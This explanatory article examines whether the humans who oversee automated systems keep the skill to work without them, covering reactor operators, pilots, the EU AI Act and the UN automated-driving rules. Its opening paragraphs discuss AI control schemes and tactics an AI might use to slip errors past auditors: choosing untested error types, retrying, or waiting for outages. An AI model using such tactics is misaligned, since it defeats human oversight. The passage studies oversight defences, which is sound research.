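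The alternatives matter most when the target detection rate is very high. In AI control, a branch of safety research that prepares for AI systems that try to cause harm, a weaker but trusted model selects suspicious outputs for people to audit. Some published schemes assume that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan replace that assumption with a measured detection rate. To catch 99% of attempts without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate, auditors would need 15.5 units of trained skill, more than six times what the reviewers in the example have. Instead of having people audit a suspicious output, control schemes can discard it and use the trusted model's own work.

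An AI system trying to get an error past people may also choose a kind of error that nobody planted in the tests, try many times, or wait for an outage. A reserve that is always large enough defeats the tactic of waiting for an outage, but not the other two.

### Which rules test unaided ability

Regulators have relied for decades on people to take over when automation fails, but few rules require anyone to show that those people can manage without it. The entries for the United States follow Gan and Gan's summary of the regulations.

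| Rule | What it requires of the person | Unaided ability |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter; a yearly operating test; yearly practice of specified abnormal events | Tested, as far as examiners make tools fail |
| US airline pilots (recent experience) | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days | Practice required, no test |
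| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No particular level of knowledge | Outside its scope |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly, since it governs the system's design | Assumed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The necessary competence, training and authority | Competence required, no test specified |
| UN Regulation 157 | Being in the driver's seat and available | Assumed |
| UN driving rules of June 2026 | For some systems, taking over on request | Assumed |

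The reactor rules come closest to Gan and Gan's procedure. Working the minimum number of shifts would by itself prove little about an operator's competence, because an operator can spend a whole quarter monitoring the plant without having to intervene. In the operating test and the simulated emergencies, operators must show what they can do. An operator who has worked too few shifts must also complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job.

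Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI checkers copy this structure, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors that reviewers must catch, not by hours. A reviewer who retains the skill with little practice would then need less unaided checking than a colleague who forgets quickly.

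The pilots' rule counts only takeoffs and landings, which are short phases of flight. A pilot can satisfy it without having flown by hand at cruising altitude, where the crew of Air France 447 lost control. Pilots also take regular proficiency checks, but in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was worried enough about manual handling errors to encourage airlines to include more hand-flying in ordinary flights and training. A joint government-industry working group made a similar recommendation later that year.

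A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were getting the extra practice it had asked for, or whether that practice was working.

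### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them for anomalies, interpret their output, override them and stay alert to automation bias. A good display and a working override meet much of this requirement, but they can't supply knowledge that the overseer lacks.

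According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An overseer who has to take over the work presumably needs to be able to do it, so a court might interpret "necessary" competence to include the ability to work without AI. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people should keep their competence while AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would still be competent when the AI is unavailable.

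Article 26 can itself leave operators without a tool. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If a hospital suspends its scan-reading software, its radiologists will have to diagnose patients without it. The same article requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months where they control them, and a hospital could test the software by comparing those logs with what later happened to patients.

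Article 4 covers AI literacy, which includes the skills to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its risks. It applies to AI systems generally, not just high-risk ones, but doesn't require employers to bring anyone up to a set standard. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says organisations need no standard course, certificate or AI officer, though it advises them to keep records of what they do. AI literacy is also different from the ability to take over. A radiologist may understand very well how scan-reading software goes wrong and still have become slow at reading scans without it.

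*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It also loosened Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, because lawmakers thought a strict duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small ones.

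| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025; looser wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The rules had been due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the postponement, but according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

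Many systems will remain outside the rules for longer. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private clinic that buys scan-reading software in 2026 and never gets a redesigned version might never have to comply with Article 26 for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

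Separate rules cover aircraft and machinery. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take account of the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Article 26 is not among the provisions to be carried over in either case. This omission probably matters more for a person supervising an AI-controlled press than for a pilot, because pilots have their own licences and checks.

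### The driver's role in automated cars

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and warns the driver if it finds too few. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before beginning to stop.

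These checks establish only that someone is awake in the driver's seat. A driver who has barely steered on a motorway for two years passes them as easily as one who drives by hand every day. The automatic stop protects against a driver who doesn't respond, but not against one who takes the wheel promptly and then swerves into the next lane.

The rules that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 go further and cover fully automated driving, including vehicles without ordinary controls. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and road trials. They must also record safety data in the vehicle and keep monitoring its performance after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in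 the draft a new United Nations*, a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting explained that the rules rely more on audited safety management, a reasoned safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

A driverless vehicle without controls has no human fallback on board, so the manufacturer has to provide another one. Other vehicles rely on a person to take over when needed. Under guidance that Britain proposed in April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a car must be able to respond to signals such as a police officer's direction to pull over or avoid a road. One class of system may do this by transferring control to the "fallback user", who then has to understand the officer's gesture and act on it, perhaps seconds after looking up from a book.

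According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters also specified in May that the user must be looking at the area relevant to the driving task. This is necessary for a safe takeover, but it shows only that the user is paying attention, not that they have the skill to drive. UN vehicle regulations cover vehicle approval and leave driving ability to national licensing authorities. Most drivers pass their practical test once, usually before they have owned a car that drives itself.
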